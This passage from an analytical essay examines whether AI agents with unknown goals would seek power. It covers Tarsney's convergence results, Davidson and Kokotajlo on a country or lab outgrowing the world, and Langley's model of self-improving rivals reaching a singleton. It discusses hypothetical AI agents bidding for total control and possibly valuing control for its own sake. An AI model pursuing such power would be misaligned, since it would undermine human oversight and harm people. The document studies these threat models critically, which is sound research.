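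In practice, one option rarely includes everything another offers, so the other two relations let the analyst relabel outcomes first, much as Turner and colleagues did in 2021. Symmetry implies that a random agent is equally likely to favour Y's set of lotteries or a relabelled copy of it. Adding lotteries to the copy can't make it less attractive, so **permuted inclusion** is weakly convergent.

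It isn't strictly convergent, because the additions may appeal only to agents that would have chosen X anyway. In Tarsney's counterexample there are three outcomes:

| | $o_1$ | $o_2$ | $o_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y, only lottery | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| X, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| X, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping the labels $o_1$ and $o_2$ turns Y's lottery into X's first lottery, so X has more power by this definition. But any agent that prefers $o_1$ chooses Y, and any that prefers $o_2$ chooses X. X's second lottery favors $o_2$ even more than its first, so adding it doesn't change any agent's choice, and the odds of choosing X or Y stay even.

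**Permuted interiority** fixes this. If X offers every small variation on the copy, agents that only just prefer Y to the copy will prefer some variation to Y, so they switch to X. These agents have a small but positive probability, which breaks the tie. The relation isn't absolutely convergent, since agents with a strong preference for Y's particular outcomes still choose Y. For example, if X makes $o_1$ about 80% likely, with some room for adjustment, and Y makes $o_3$ exactly 80% likely, an agent that cares only about $o_3$ chooses Y.

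### No ranking covers every choice

All four relations leave many pairs of branches unranked. Tarsney proves that no measure can score every branch so that a random agent is always more likely to choose the higher-scoring one, and the proof needs only two options.

Suppose there are three outcomes. Option A lets the agent remove one, giving the other two probability 1/2 each. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, giving the other two 1/5 each. Suppose also that one agent has a single bad outcome and another has a single good outcome.

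| Values of the three outcomes | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 | A |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 | B |

The agent with one bad outcome chooses A to rule that outcome out, and the agent with one good outcome chooses B to make that outcome more likely. This holds whichever outcome is the bad or good one. A random agent therefore almost certainly chooses A if nearly all agents are of the first kind, and B if nearly all are of the second. Both populations can satisfy symmetry, regularity and the ban on indifference, so ranking either option above the other is wrong for one of the populations, and ranking them equally is wrong for both.

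Tarsney tries one natural score, the agent's average power to bring about an event, where an event is any set of outcomes. In this example, A scores about 0.69 and B 0.65. The score is well defined, but it is wrong for every agent with one good outcome.

Someone who knows more about the goals can predict the choice better. If the values are rescaled so that the best outcome is worth 1, the worst 0 and the remaining one $m$, then A is worth $(1+m)/2$ and B is worth $(3+m)/5$, so the agent chooses A whenever $m$ is above 1/3. If the three original values are independent and uniform, this happens with probability 2/3. This prediction, like POWER, depends on the assumed distribution of goals, and a different distribution could reverse it.

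The two options are roughly the ability to block a few outcomes and the ability to bring about one. A government might have to guess which of these a new AI system would prefer. Saying that the system seeks "power" isn't enough to predict this without some idea of what the system wants.

### When total control is within reach

Tarsney's impossibility result matters less when one of the options is absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option can be worth more than that to an expected-utility maximiser, though some can be worth as much. For example, the agent with one bad outcome already gets 1 from option A, so absolute power would add nothing. Real agents can't be certain of getting whatever they want, but expected utility changes smoothly with the probabilities, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

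Suppose that each of the three outcomes has a 1/3 chance if the agent does nothing. The agent can instead bid for total control, which gives it its best outcome with probability $q$ and its worst outcome otherwise. If it values the best, middle and worst outcomes at 1, $m$ and 0, the bid is worth $q$ and doing nothing is worth $(1+m)/3$. The agent makes the bid if $q$ is above $(1+m)/3$, which lies between 1/3 and 2/3 because $m$ lies between 0 and 1. Every agent therefore makes the bid when $q$ is 0.9, and none does when $q$ is 0.1, whatever their goals. When $q$ is between 1/3 and 2/3, the choice depends on the agent's goal.

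Convergence therefore predicts a lot about agents with unknown goals if a single agent has a good chance of near-total control. It may predict rather little in a world of many balanced powers. There, Tarsney writes, even the strongest agent can't aspire to anything like absolute power, and seeking it usually brings great risks and closes off other attractive options, such as a quiet private life. Agents would still have reasons to survive and to learn things when doing so requires little sacrifice, but many of their choices would resemble the one between A and B, where gaining one kind of power means giving up another.

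Claim (a), that agents with most final goals seek power, therefore depends partly on claims (b) and (c). The probability $q$ is high only if one party can get far ahead of the rest (b) and can then take control and keep it (c). Bostrom's strongest statement about resources assumed a singleton without rivals, and the gamble shows why that assumption matters.

This reasoning is not circular if the evidence for (b) and (c) comes from elsewhere, such as facts about growth and conflict. But it is easy to count the same assumption twice. Someone who thinks that AI systems will take over because they will seek total power, and that they will seek it because they would probably get it, still needs an independent estimate of $q$. Whether a bid is worthwhile also depends on the value of the alternative. If the agent can expect 0.8 without making a bid, a 70% chance of total control is no longer enough.

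### Is power valuable by definition?

Gallow warns that some definitions of power make it a tautology that power is useful. One such definition is the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up. He says that birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are also useful in this sense if you give up nothing to have them, yet nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will pursue them. If power instead means having more options, the claim is no longer trivial but may be false, since choosing among many options takes effort and other people may resent whoever has them.

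Tarsney quotes the first part of this objection and accepts that his results on inclusion and interiority are elementary. His definitions, unlike the one Gallow criticises, don't mention the agent's own ends. He argues that the results still matter because they imply that an agent may accept sacrifices or risks to gain power, so they aren't limited to cases where power is free. They also give a single explanation of why survival and information should be useful. He compares them to Good's theorem that free information never hurts an expected-utility maximiser, which people find instructive even though information is almost never free.

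The reply works better for interiority than for inclusion. A free candle also gives an agent more power in the sense of inclusion, because the agent can do everything it could do before and light a candle as well, but most agents would presumably pay nothing for it. Interiority is more demanding, since the candle would have to help with every possible end. Applying the theorem therefore requires a further claim, that a real resource such as money or computing power comes close to helping with every end. The theorem does not establish this claim, which could be false for a particular agent. The theorem is true but modest, and it is important only when combined with facts about resources.

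An agent can also gain power in this sense without harming anyone. Thorstad makes a similar point about POWER, arguing that an agent that puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals might want to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

### Agents that dislike seeking power

An agent might also object to power-seeking in itself and refuse to do it even when it would lead to a better outcome. Tarsney thinks nothing could be absolutely convergent for such agents, because we can never rule out an arbitrarily strong aversion to a particular kind of action. Weak and strict convergence might still hold. If we know nothing about the agent, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so the two cancel out on average, and power is still useful.

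Preferences about the act itself only partly cancel out, however, because a strong preference can outweigh the act's usefulness. Suppose seeking power would improve an agent's expected outcome by 0.2, and the agent also assigns the act itself a value drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. It seeks power whenever that value is above −0.2, which happens 60% of the time. Without a preference about the act itself, it would always seek power.

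Thorstad points out that survival may serve one of an agent's goals and conflict with another, such as respect for people's preferences. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know all its goals and how much weight each has. Tarsney and Gallow avoid this problem formally by using a single function to represent all the agent's goals. But they then draw the entire combination at random, including any respect for people's preferences.

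Neither Gallow nor Tarsney claims that real systems get their goals at random. Gallow grants random desires for the sake of argument, but notes that an agent trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to have any other particular desire. Tarsney says explicitly that he hasn't argued that the goals of future AI agents will be anything close to random, and he allows that they could predictably dislike power. If developers successfully train an aversion to seizing control, it will be more common than a desire for control, so the two won't cancel out and agents will be safer than the random-goals model implies. Agents would be more dangerous than the model implies if training on long and difficult tasks happened to teach them to value control for its own sake.

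## Unequal growth between rival economies

The simplest models of claim (b), that one party can get arbitrarily far ahead of the others, give each rival a size $S$, which might stand for economic output or the quality of its software. They assume that growth depends on size:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = kS^p$$

The constant $k$ scales the growth rate, and the growth exponent $p$ determines whether a larger rival grows proportionally faster. Most of the disagreement about runaway leaders is about the value of $p$ and how easily followers can copy the leader.

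### The growth law

Dividing both sides by $S$ gives the proportional growth rate, $kS^{p-1}$. Take two isolated rivals with the same $k$ and $p$, so that neither trades with the other, copies it or fights it. The logarithm of their ratio changes at the difference between their growth rates:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{S_1}{S_2} = k\left(S_1^{\,p-1} - S_2^{\,p-1}\right)$$

Let $S_1$ be the larger. If $p$ is below 1, the bracket is negative and the ratio shrinks towards 1. If $p$ is exactly 1, the bracket is zero and the ratio never changes. If $p$ is above 1, the bracket is positive and the ratio grows without limit. With $k = 1$ and starting sizes of 1.1 and 1.0, the ratio of leader to follower goes like this:

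| Time | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 11 |

At $p = 2$ the leader's size is $1.1/(1 - 1.1t)$, which reaches infinity at about $t = 0.909$. The follower has only reached 11 by then.

At $p = 2$, both rivals move along the same curve, with the follower always about 0.09 time units behind. They grow more and more within that delay, so the ratio between them increases without bound.

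At $p = 1$, the more efficient rival, with the higher $k$, eventually wins, however small it starts. At $p = 2$, the rival with the larger product of $k$ and starting size wins, so a follower that starts at 1.0 can beat a leader that starts at 1.1 only if the follower's $k$ is more than 10% higher.

Chemists and biologists know this law from self-copying molecules. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry (2012), in *The monetary growth order*, credit Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster with an early discussion of it, in work on the origin of the genetic code. Szathmáry later worked out which molecules survive at each exponent. Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, give the outcomes as "survival of everybody" below 1, survival of the fittest at 1 and "survival of the common" above 1. Eigen and Schuster thought that only growth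 with an exponent above 1 could explain how a single genetic code became permanently fixed.

Self-copying alone doesn't guarantee a runaway leader. According to Karev and Koonin, nearly all the artificial replicators that chemists have studied grow with an exponent of 1/2, mainly because finished copies get in the way of further copying. An exponent of 2 needs something stronger. In the simplest scheme in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* (2017), two existing copies have to come together to make a third, so a common molecule has a large advantage over a rare one. (In the chemists' models the competitors usually share one food supply, which isolated economies do not.)

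### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson applied the $p > 1$ case to countries. He looked for a way to gain a decisive strategic advantage without aggression, and set aside whether other countries would intervene by force.

National economies have recently grown roughly exponentially, so a country with eight times another's output keeps that ratio if both grow at the same rate. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all the work people do, because output could then pay for more labour, which would produce more output. Doubling the factories and the workforce should roughly double output, which by itself gives an exponent of about 1. But a bigger workforce also makes more discoveries, which raises the exponent above 1.

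If the leader's economy is 50% larger than the follower's and both grow 3% a year, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If both economies then accelerate along the same path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, that lead equals seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times the size of the follower's and produces more than 99% of their combined output.

The historical evidence for accelerating growth comes from Davidson's earlier report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). World output growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. A power law fits the data back to 10,000 BCE quite well and, if extended, reaches infinity in 2047. But output per person in the richest countries has grown at about 2% a year for more than a century. Davidson attributes this to richer people beginning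 to have fewer children in the late 19th century, so that more output no longer meant more workers and more ideas. AI that could replace workers would restore that link. This is a reasonable account of both trends, although the older data are poor and the restoration of the link is a prediction. The economists in the survey he cites expected annual growth per person to average 2.1% up to 2100.

Davidson then considers four objections to his argument that the biggest country could pull away.

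**Trade.** Countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading, the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can stop trading with the rest without being outgrown. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could give it that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%, and if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 73%. For China the figure would be two thirds. The comparison with Britain is loose, since its rise took four centuries and started from only 1%.

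Davidson also points out that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. The shares he lists add up to 50.5%, which is barely enough in the equation. At $p = 2$, a bloc that starts with 50.5% has to grow about 4,850-fold to produce 99% of world output, while a country that starts with 73% has to grow only 59-fold. Physical limits are therefore much more likely to stop the bloc than the country before it reaches 99%.

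No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, require machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows to build them itself. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. The leading country would keep its share of world output and could recover within weeks or months if growth was fast enough. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

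This conclusion depends heavily on both sides losing the same share of their output. If a leader with 60% of world output loses two thirds of it, while the others trade among themselves and lose only half, each side is left with the same amount and the leader no longer has a majority. The leader would need to know in advance which side depended more on the other, and nobody has much experience of cutting such ties.

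**Diffusion.** A leader has to discover new technologies, while followers can copy them. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly for this reason. Davidson finds this the most convincing of the four objections. Customers who buy access to a company's AI can train their own models on its outputs, a practice known as distillation. Announcements can also help followers. Davidson thinks OpenAI helped its rivals by publishing a graph showing that its o1 model improved when it had more computing power to think with. A foreign rival can also take apart any chip or robot it manages to buy.

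To prevent this diffusion, a government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. AI labour is most valuable alongside factories, raw materials and manual workers, and most of those are abroad. For instance, American AI might instruct workers building robots in a German factory, and the new robots would then be in Germany. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world only with a concerted effort to prevent diffusion. He can imagine that effort coming from a small group that had seized power, or from a group of allies that extended today's export controls on chips.

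A bloc that outgrows everyone else sets a precedent for some of its members to do the same to the rest. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, nothing stops 26 of the bloc's members from then outgrowing the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this may prefer that no bloc forms. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has less to fear because its government can prevent a breakaway. The second answer assumes that the government stays stronger than the companies it governs, which is doubtful if most of the growth takes place inside one or two of them.

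### Unclaimed resources

Davidson has a separate argument, based on resources in space, that doesn't depend on accelerating growth. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would dominate any economy confined to Earth. But a country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, particularly if other countries saw what was at stake. Expanding into space would make a moderate lead overwhelming only if the first country to arrive could take far more than its share, and Davidson leaves open whether it could.

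Even dividing space resources in proportion to economic output could make a temporary lead permanent. Growth has to stop accelerating as technology approaches its limits, and followers can then catch up. But if the leader has 90% of world output before that happens and claims 90% of the solar system, the followers can match its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy. This assumes the leader can hold what it claims, which depends on law and force and can't be determined from a growth model.

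### Copying at human speed

In comments on the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, first author of *AI 2027*, disagreed with Davidson about diffusion. He argued that people leak secrets, spy and take products apart at a human pace. If a leader's economy ran a hundred times faster than normal, its rivals' engineers would still need months to understand a new device, which would be obsolete by the time they copied it. He also expected spying to become harder, because the important secrets would be known to AI systems in a data centre rather than to an industry full of people.

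Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too. If AI makes inventing a hundred times faster, he argued, it should speed up copying at least as much, since a copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo had imagined that only one side would have superintelligence. In a scenario like *AI 2027*, he estimated, a developer six months behind might do research about a hundred times more slowly than the leader.

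Davidson accepted that such a gap could make copying too slow, but he expected it to be temporary. Software progress would eventually run out and the followers would catch up, while the slower work of building factories and robots might still have years to go. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial booms to overlap. He thought a small country such as Israel, or a single company, might outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

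Their main disagreement is therefore about how fast physical capital can multiply. In the essay's example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires \$1 trillion of factories and machines and has nine months to overtake the \$400 trillion that the rest of the world owns, so its capital has to double every month. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year just after AI matches human abilities. He later decided that he should have based this estimate on the more capable AI available at the end of the software boom, which makes the example more plausible, though he would still bet against it. Existing firms such as ASML are another obstacle, because they could hold out for a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the second-place developer.

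### Adding a catch-up term

A small change to the growth law makes it easier to see what the two of them disagree about. This is an illustration with made-up numbers. Let both rivals grow with $p = 2$, and let the follower also gain from copying, in proportion to how far behind it is:

$$\frac{dS_1}{dt} = kS_1^2 \qquad\qquad \frac{dS_2}{dt} = kS_2^2 + d\,(S_1 - S_2)$$

The constant $d$ is the speed of diffusion. Let $x = S_2/S_1$ be the follower's size relative to the leader. Its rate of change is

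$$x' = \frac{S_2'}{S_1} - x\,\frac{S_1'}{S_1} = kx^2S_1 + d(1-x) - kxS_1 = (1-x)(d - kS_1x)$$

Since $S_1x$ is just $S_2$, the last term is $kS_2$, the growth rate the follower would have without copying. The follower catches up while that rate is below $d$ and falls behind once it is above $d$. With $k = 1$, $d = 2$ and a follower that starts at half the leader's size:

| Leader's size | Follower's own growth rate | Follower as a share of leader |
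|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 71% |
| 2.8 | 2.0 | 73% |
| 10 | 6.1 | 61% |
| 100 | 19 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 28 | 3% |

Diffusion at first appears strong enough to keep the rivals together, but the leader eventually pulls away. The outcome depends on when physical limits end the acceleration. If it ends before the leader has grown about 18-fold, the follower finishes better off relative to the leader than it started. If it continues until the leader has grown a thousandfold, the follower is almost irrelevant, at least for as long as the leader can keep its gains. If copying continues after growth stops, the gap closes again, so the leader would have to use its advantage quickly.

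Kokotajlo assumes that copying happens at human speed, which makes $d$ constant. If copying instead speeds up in proportion to the follower's size, which is closer to Davidson's view, then $d = cS_2$. The second bracket becomes $(c - k)S_2$, and the follower catches up at every stage as long as $c$ is greater than $k$. So a model with an exponent of 2 can end with a dominant leader or with equal rivals, depending on whether copying speeds up as the follower grows.

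### Is the exponent above 1 for AI research?

Most of the recent evidence is about software, where the feedback should be fastest because a developer can put a better model to work on research almost immediately. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write the growth of software quality $A$ as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\,1+\lambda-\beta}$$

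Here $\lambda$ measures how much more research gets done per year with more researchers, and $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. They assume that AI has fully automated the research, so that better software means proportionally more researchers. Averaging estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research, they get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, which gives an exponent of 1.39. If that exponent held and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

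The exponent is above 1 only if $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1, and estimates of $r$ are very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals for two of the three areas extend well below 1, one of them down to 0.38. According to Chan and colleagues, the estimates could be too high because they come from years when computing power grew rapidly, and may credit researchers with gains that came from the added computing power. They could also be too low because they mostly ignore improvements made after a model's initial training.

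A value of 1.40 for $\lambda$ is surprising too. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate one another's work. If $\lambda$ were 0.5 and $r$ stayed the same, the exponent would be about 1.14.

The exponent's exact value matters for claim (b). An isolated leader that starts 10% ahead has to grow about 980-fold to become 99 times as large as its rival if $p = 2$, but about 270,000-fold if $p = 1.39$. In Chan and colleagues' model, that much growth would still happen within 19 months, since each doubling takes only 76% as long as the one before. But it is far less obvious that AI software could double 18 more times on fixed hardware than that it could double ten times.

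Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself, even though research isn't fully automated yet. They calculate the percentage by which research speeds up when software efficiency rises by 1%, counting every route by which one affects the other. This percentage plays the role of $p$, so acceleration sustains itself if it is above 1. They roughly estimate that, for this to happen, each one-point gain on a standard index of AI capabilities would have to make research at least 15% more productive. The actual increase since coding agents appeared has been about 9%, so $p$ seems to be below 1 for now, though they think it is rising. This is consistent with Chan and colleagues' estimate of 1.39, because that applies only after full automation.

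OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of how far away that is. It reported in November that the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) noted that success was very uneven, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for complex code for running models. Researchers presumably hand over the tasks they expect an agent to manage, so the share of all research that agents could do is probably lower, though the doubling since March is harder to discount.

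An acceleration can end early when AI improves some processes much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system with two processes that each use half of its computing at first. If AI reduces one process's computing to almost nothing while the other's stays the same, the system becomes only twice as efficient, however fast the first process improved. They expect "growth spurts" of this kind.

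Experiments may be another bottleneck, since they need computing power as well as researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI firms, and its baseline estimate is that labour can readily substitute for computing power. This conclusion could reverse if progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest training runs, because those runs keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues regard the question as unresolved.

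Even a clear result for software wouldn't settle Davidson's argument, because his $S$ is a country's output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise output. Software could accelerate for years while factories, mines and power stations grew at an ordinary pace. The leader would then have much better AI than its rivals, but its economy wouldn't have outgrown theirs.

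### How far behind are the followers?

The gap between AI developers is currently a few months. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate by Edwards and Emberson that open models, whose weights anyone can download, are four months behind the best closed ones. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the leading models. Both comparisons exclude leading developers' unreleased systems, so the real lead in research may be longer.

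Short lags suggest diffusion is fast, but they don't show it would keep up with an acceleration. Chan and colleagues estimate that training efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months, so a follower four months behind is less efficient by a factor of roughly 1.9. If followers stayed four months behind along the path with an exponent of 1.39, that gap would grow to a factor of about 18 by the time the leader's progress was ten times as fast as today. To keep the gap at 1.9, they would have to cut the lag to about 16 days. Kokotajlo's argument implies that they couldn't, while Davidson's reply implies that they might if they had good enough AI of their own. A lag that stayed at four months while progress sped up would therefore be evidence for Kokotajlo's argument, even though the followers would seem to be keeping pace.

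## Self-improving rivals that share one pool of resources

AI developers bid for the same chips, electricity and engineers, so one developer's gain can be another's loss. The growth law for isolated rivals omits this competition. Langley's *The Singleton Attractor* (May 2026), a single-author manuscript, models rivals that improve themselves while competing for a fixed pool of resources. The model builds on earlier attempts to describe a single self-improving system.

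### One system improving itself

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed an equation that the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* gives as

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Suppose the system does all the work on itself, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence $I$. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles, then $dI/dt$ is proportional to $I^2$ and intelligence reaches infinity in finite time.

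One of Bostrom's example curves does so after 18 months. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out that Bostrom offered the equations "for illustration only" and expected the assumption behind that curve to fail near the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner.

The equation is hard to use for more than illustration. According to *What is optimization power, formally?*, *Superintelligence* never properly defines optimisation power except through recalcitrance and the rate of change. If progress doubles in speed, the effort may have doubled or the difficulty may have halved, and the equation fits either way. The equation becomes testable only when something measurable, such as researcher-hours, stands in for effort. One complaint in the reading group's discussion in *Superintelligence 6* is that Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance relies on one-off gains from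 spare hardware and content, which developers have probably used up already.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much further improvement a system gets by reinvesting each improvement in itself. He compared this return to the number $k$ in a nuclear pile, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1 and grows if $k$ is above 1. The first pile, in Chicago in 1942, had a $k$ of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. About 0.6% of its neutrons arrived late, and without that delay its output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same $k$.

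The delay matters for AI too. A system that improves by rewriting its own code can reinvest the gain at once, while one that needs better chips must wait for a factory to make them. Yudkowsky expected high returns with short delays, partly because the evolution of human intelligence shows no sign that each step took ten times as long as the one before.

He also considered what happens if computing speed doubles every 18 months and the researchers run on computers. The next doubling takes 9 months, the one after 4.5, and speed reaches infinity after 36 months. He didn't believe this forecast, but thought that any reasonable account of why chips improve would predict faster improvement from faster researchers. He left the choice of growth curve as an open problem, and proposed listing possible curves and discarding those that history contradicts.

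In his paper, Yudkowsky also expected one project to pull ahead of its rivals if AI designs were too different to exchange improvements, and many to advance together if they could easily copy or trade them. Humans left chimpanzees behind, for example, because useful human genes didn't spread to chimpanzees. But he thought that high enough returns would produce a single winner whatever the other conditions. A lead of seven days could be decisive if the last stage of growth took less than a week. Hoffman adds in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* that self-improvement leads to a singleton only if it is the fastest way to make progress. A project working alone could improve itself quickly and still lose to rivals that buy and sell improvements.

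### Langley's assumptions

Langley's model comes down to five assumptions:

1. A single number, $S$, describes each agent's capability.
2. Every agent seeks resources, whatever its final goal.
3. The pool of resources is fixed, and an agent's share of it depends on its capability: agent $i$ gets $S_i^\alpha / \sum_j S_j^\alpha$.
4. An agent's growth is its share multiplied by $S^{1-\beta}$.
5. $\beta$ is positive while capability is low and falls below zero once capability passes a threshold $T$.

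The exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly an agent's share of resources depends on its capability. At $\alpha = 0$ all agents get equal shares. At $\alpha = 1$ an agent twice as capable as another gets twice as much, and at $\alpha = 2$ four times as much.

Langley's $\beta$ is another way of writing the growth exponent, with $p = 1 - \beta$, and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in Chan and colleagues' model of AI research. A $\beta$ of 0.3 means $p = 0.7$ and slower-than-exponential growth, while a $\beta$ of −0.3 means $p = 1.3$ and growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Langley presented an earlier version of the model under the name ninjahawk in the blog post *Godlike Causal Eventuality*, which credits the growth equation to Yudkowsky and the second assumption to Omohundro.

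### When the leader pulls away

Take two agents with the same constant $\beta$, and let $S_1$ be the larger. The ratio between them changes according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{S_1}{S_2} = \frac{S_1^{\,\alpha-\beta} - S_2^{\,\alpha-\beta}}{S_1^{\,\alpha} + S_2^{\,\alpha}}$$

If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, the right-hand side is positive and the leader pulls away. If the two are equal, the ratio stays the same, and if $\alpha$ is smaller, the follower catches up.

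Dividing one agent's growth equation by the other's gives more detail, because the shared pool cancels out:

$$\frac{dS_2}{dS_1} = \left(\frac{S_2}{S_1}\right)^{1+\alpha-\beta}$$

Two isolated rivals with a growth exponent of $p + \alpha$ would obey the same equation. As far as the ratio is concerned, competing for a pool has the same effect as adding $\alpha$ to the growth exponent. For $\alpha$ above $\beta$, the solution is

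$$S_2^{-(\alpha-\beta)} - S_1^{-(\alpha-\beta)} = \text{constant}$$

As the leader grows, its term shrinks towards zero, so the follower approaches a fixed ceiling. The table shows the ratio of leader to follower when they start at 1.1 and 1.0 and $\beta$ is 0.5:

| Leader's size | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 2.15 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 32 |
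| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 2,260 |

In the last column, the follower never gets beyond about 462, however large the leader becomes.

With $\beta = 0.5$, each agent's own growth slows as it gets bigger, and two isolated rivals would end up level. The leader pulls away in the last column only because the third assumption gives it a growing share of the pool. Neither agent crosses what Langley calls the critical threshold, where $\beta$ turns negative. In this model, a rule that gives resources to the more capable agent fast enough is therefore sufficient to produce a runaway leader, even without an intelligence explosion.

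Proposition 3.11 of the manuscript and the equations above both imply that the gap in this case grows as a power of time, although Langley describes it as exponential. Once the leader has nearly the whole pool, its growth is close to $S^{1-\beta}$, so its size increases roughly as $t^{1/\beta}$ while the follower stays near its ceiling. With $\beta = 0.5$, doubling the elapsed time makes the gap about four times as large. The factor by which the gap grows each year keeps falling towards 1. Exponential growth, in which that factor stays constant, occurs only if $\beta$ is exactly zero.

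### Infinity in finite time

The threshold does make a great difference to speed. If $\beta$ is negative, the leader reaches infinity at a definite date while the follower is still finite. With two agents the leader always has at least half the pool, so from size $S$ it takes no longer than

$$\frac{2}{|\beta|\,S^{|\beta|}}$$

For $\beta = -0.3$ and a size of 10, that is about 3.3 time units. In one of the blog post's simulations, after 6.8 time units, the leader was 1.55 times as capable as its rival without the threshold and about 19 million times as capable with it.

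The model does not specify the length of a time unit. The post uses ten million years when it applies the model to alien civilisations, but the equations would work equally well with a week.

The manuscript has no proof for more than two agents. If all the agents follow the same rule for $\beta$ and there is no noise, the argument above still holds, because the total in the denominator cancels for every pair. The order of the agents never changes, and when the leader goes to infinity every other agent stays below its own ceiling. The post reports that the initial leader won all 200 simulated contests among ten agents and that the weakest always dropped out first. Under these conditions no other result was possible, so the simulations confirm that the code works but add no evidence for the theory.

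The post also fits a formula for how long the leader takes to get ten times as far ahead. Doubling the number of agents almost doubles the time, since each then starts with about half the share of resources. A doubled initial lead shortens it by only about 10%.

### Competitive exclusion

A related principle in ecology, competitive exclusion, is that two species that live on exactly the same limited resource can't coexist indefinitely. If one grows even slightly faster, its ratio to the other increases as $e^{(r_1 - r_2)t}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the growth rates of the faster and slower species. With a difference of 0.01 per time unit, the ratio grows a thousandfold in about 690 units.

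Species in nature often coexist by using different resources. *Godlike Causal Eventuality* tests this idea with two agents by varying how much their resources overlap. After 15 time units, the leader was on average about 265,000 times as capable as its rival when they shared everything, and still 1,103 times as capable when they shared nothing. The second figure is what the ordinary growth law predicts for isolated rivals once $p$ is above 1, though ninjahawk found it surprising and presents it as a correction to earlier work.

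In practice, a developer with its own data centres resembles a species with its own food supply. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether better software alone could sustain an intelligence explosion on a fixed amount of hardware. If it could, a developer might get far ahead of its rivals without taking any of their chips.

The post concludes that a stable balance requires one agent to be permanently unable to cross the threshold. This seems mistaken, because a rival that can cross it would then win more easily. With separate resources, both agents have to stay below the threshold, and the gap between them then closes.

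Exclusion also depends on how much of their resources rivals must use to compete. Inside Science describes a biological model in which organisms become more competitive by using energy they could have used elsewhere. A tree that grows tall to reach the light, for example, can't grow as many leaves. In the model, some organisms specialise in competing while others live on poorer resources. When the stakes are high, this coexistence breaks down, and competitive ability rises and falls in cycles.

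In Langley's model, the number that measures an agent's capability also determines its share of resources, so the agent doesn't have to use any resources to win more. A leading developer that spent a third of its budget on buying up chips and keeping rivals out would have less left for research. That could slow it down, or even let a rival that spent everything on research overtake it.

### Can the followers combine?

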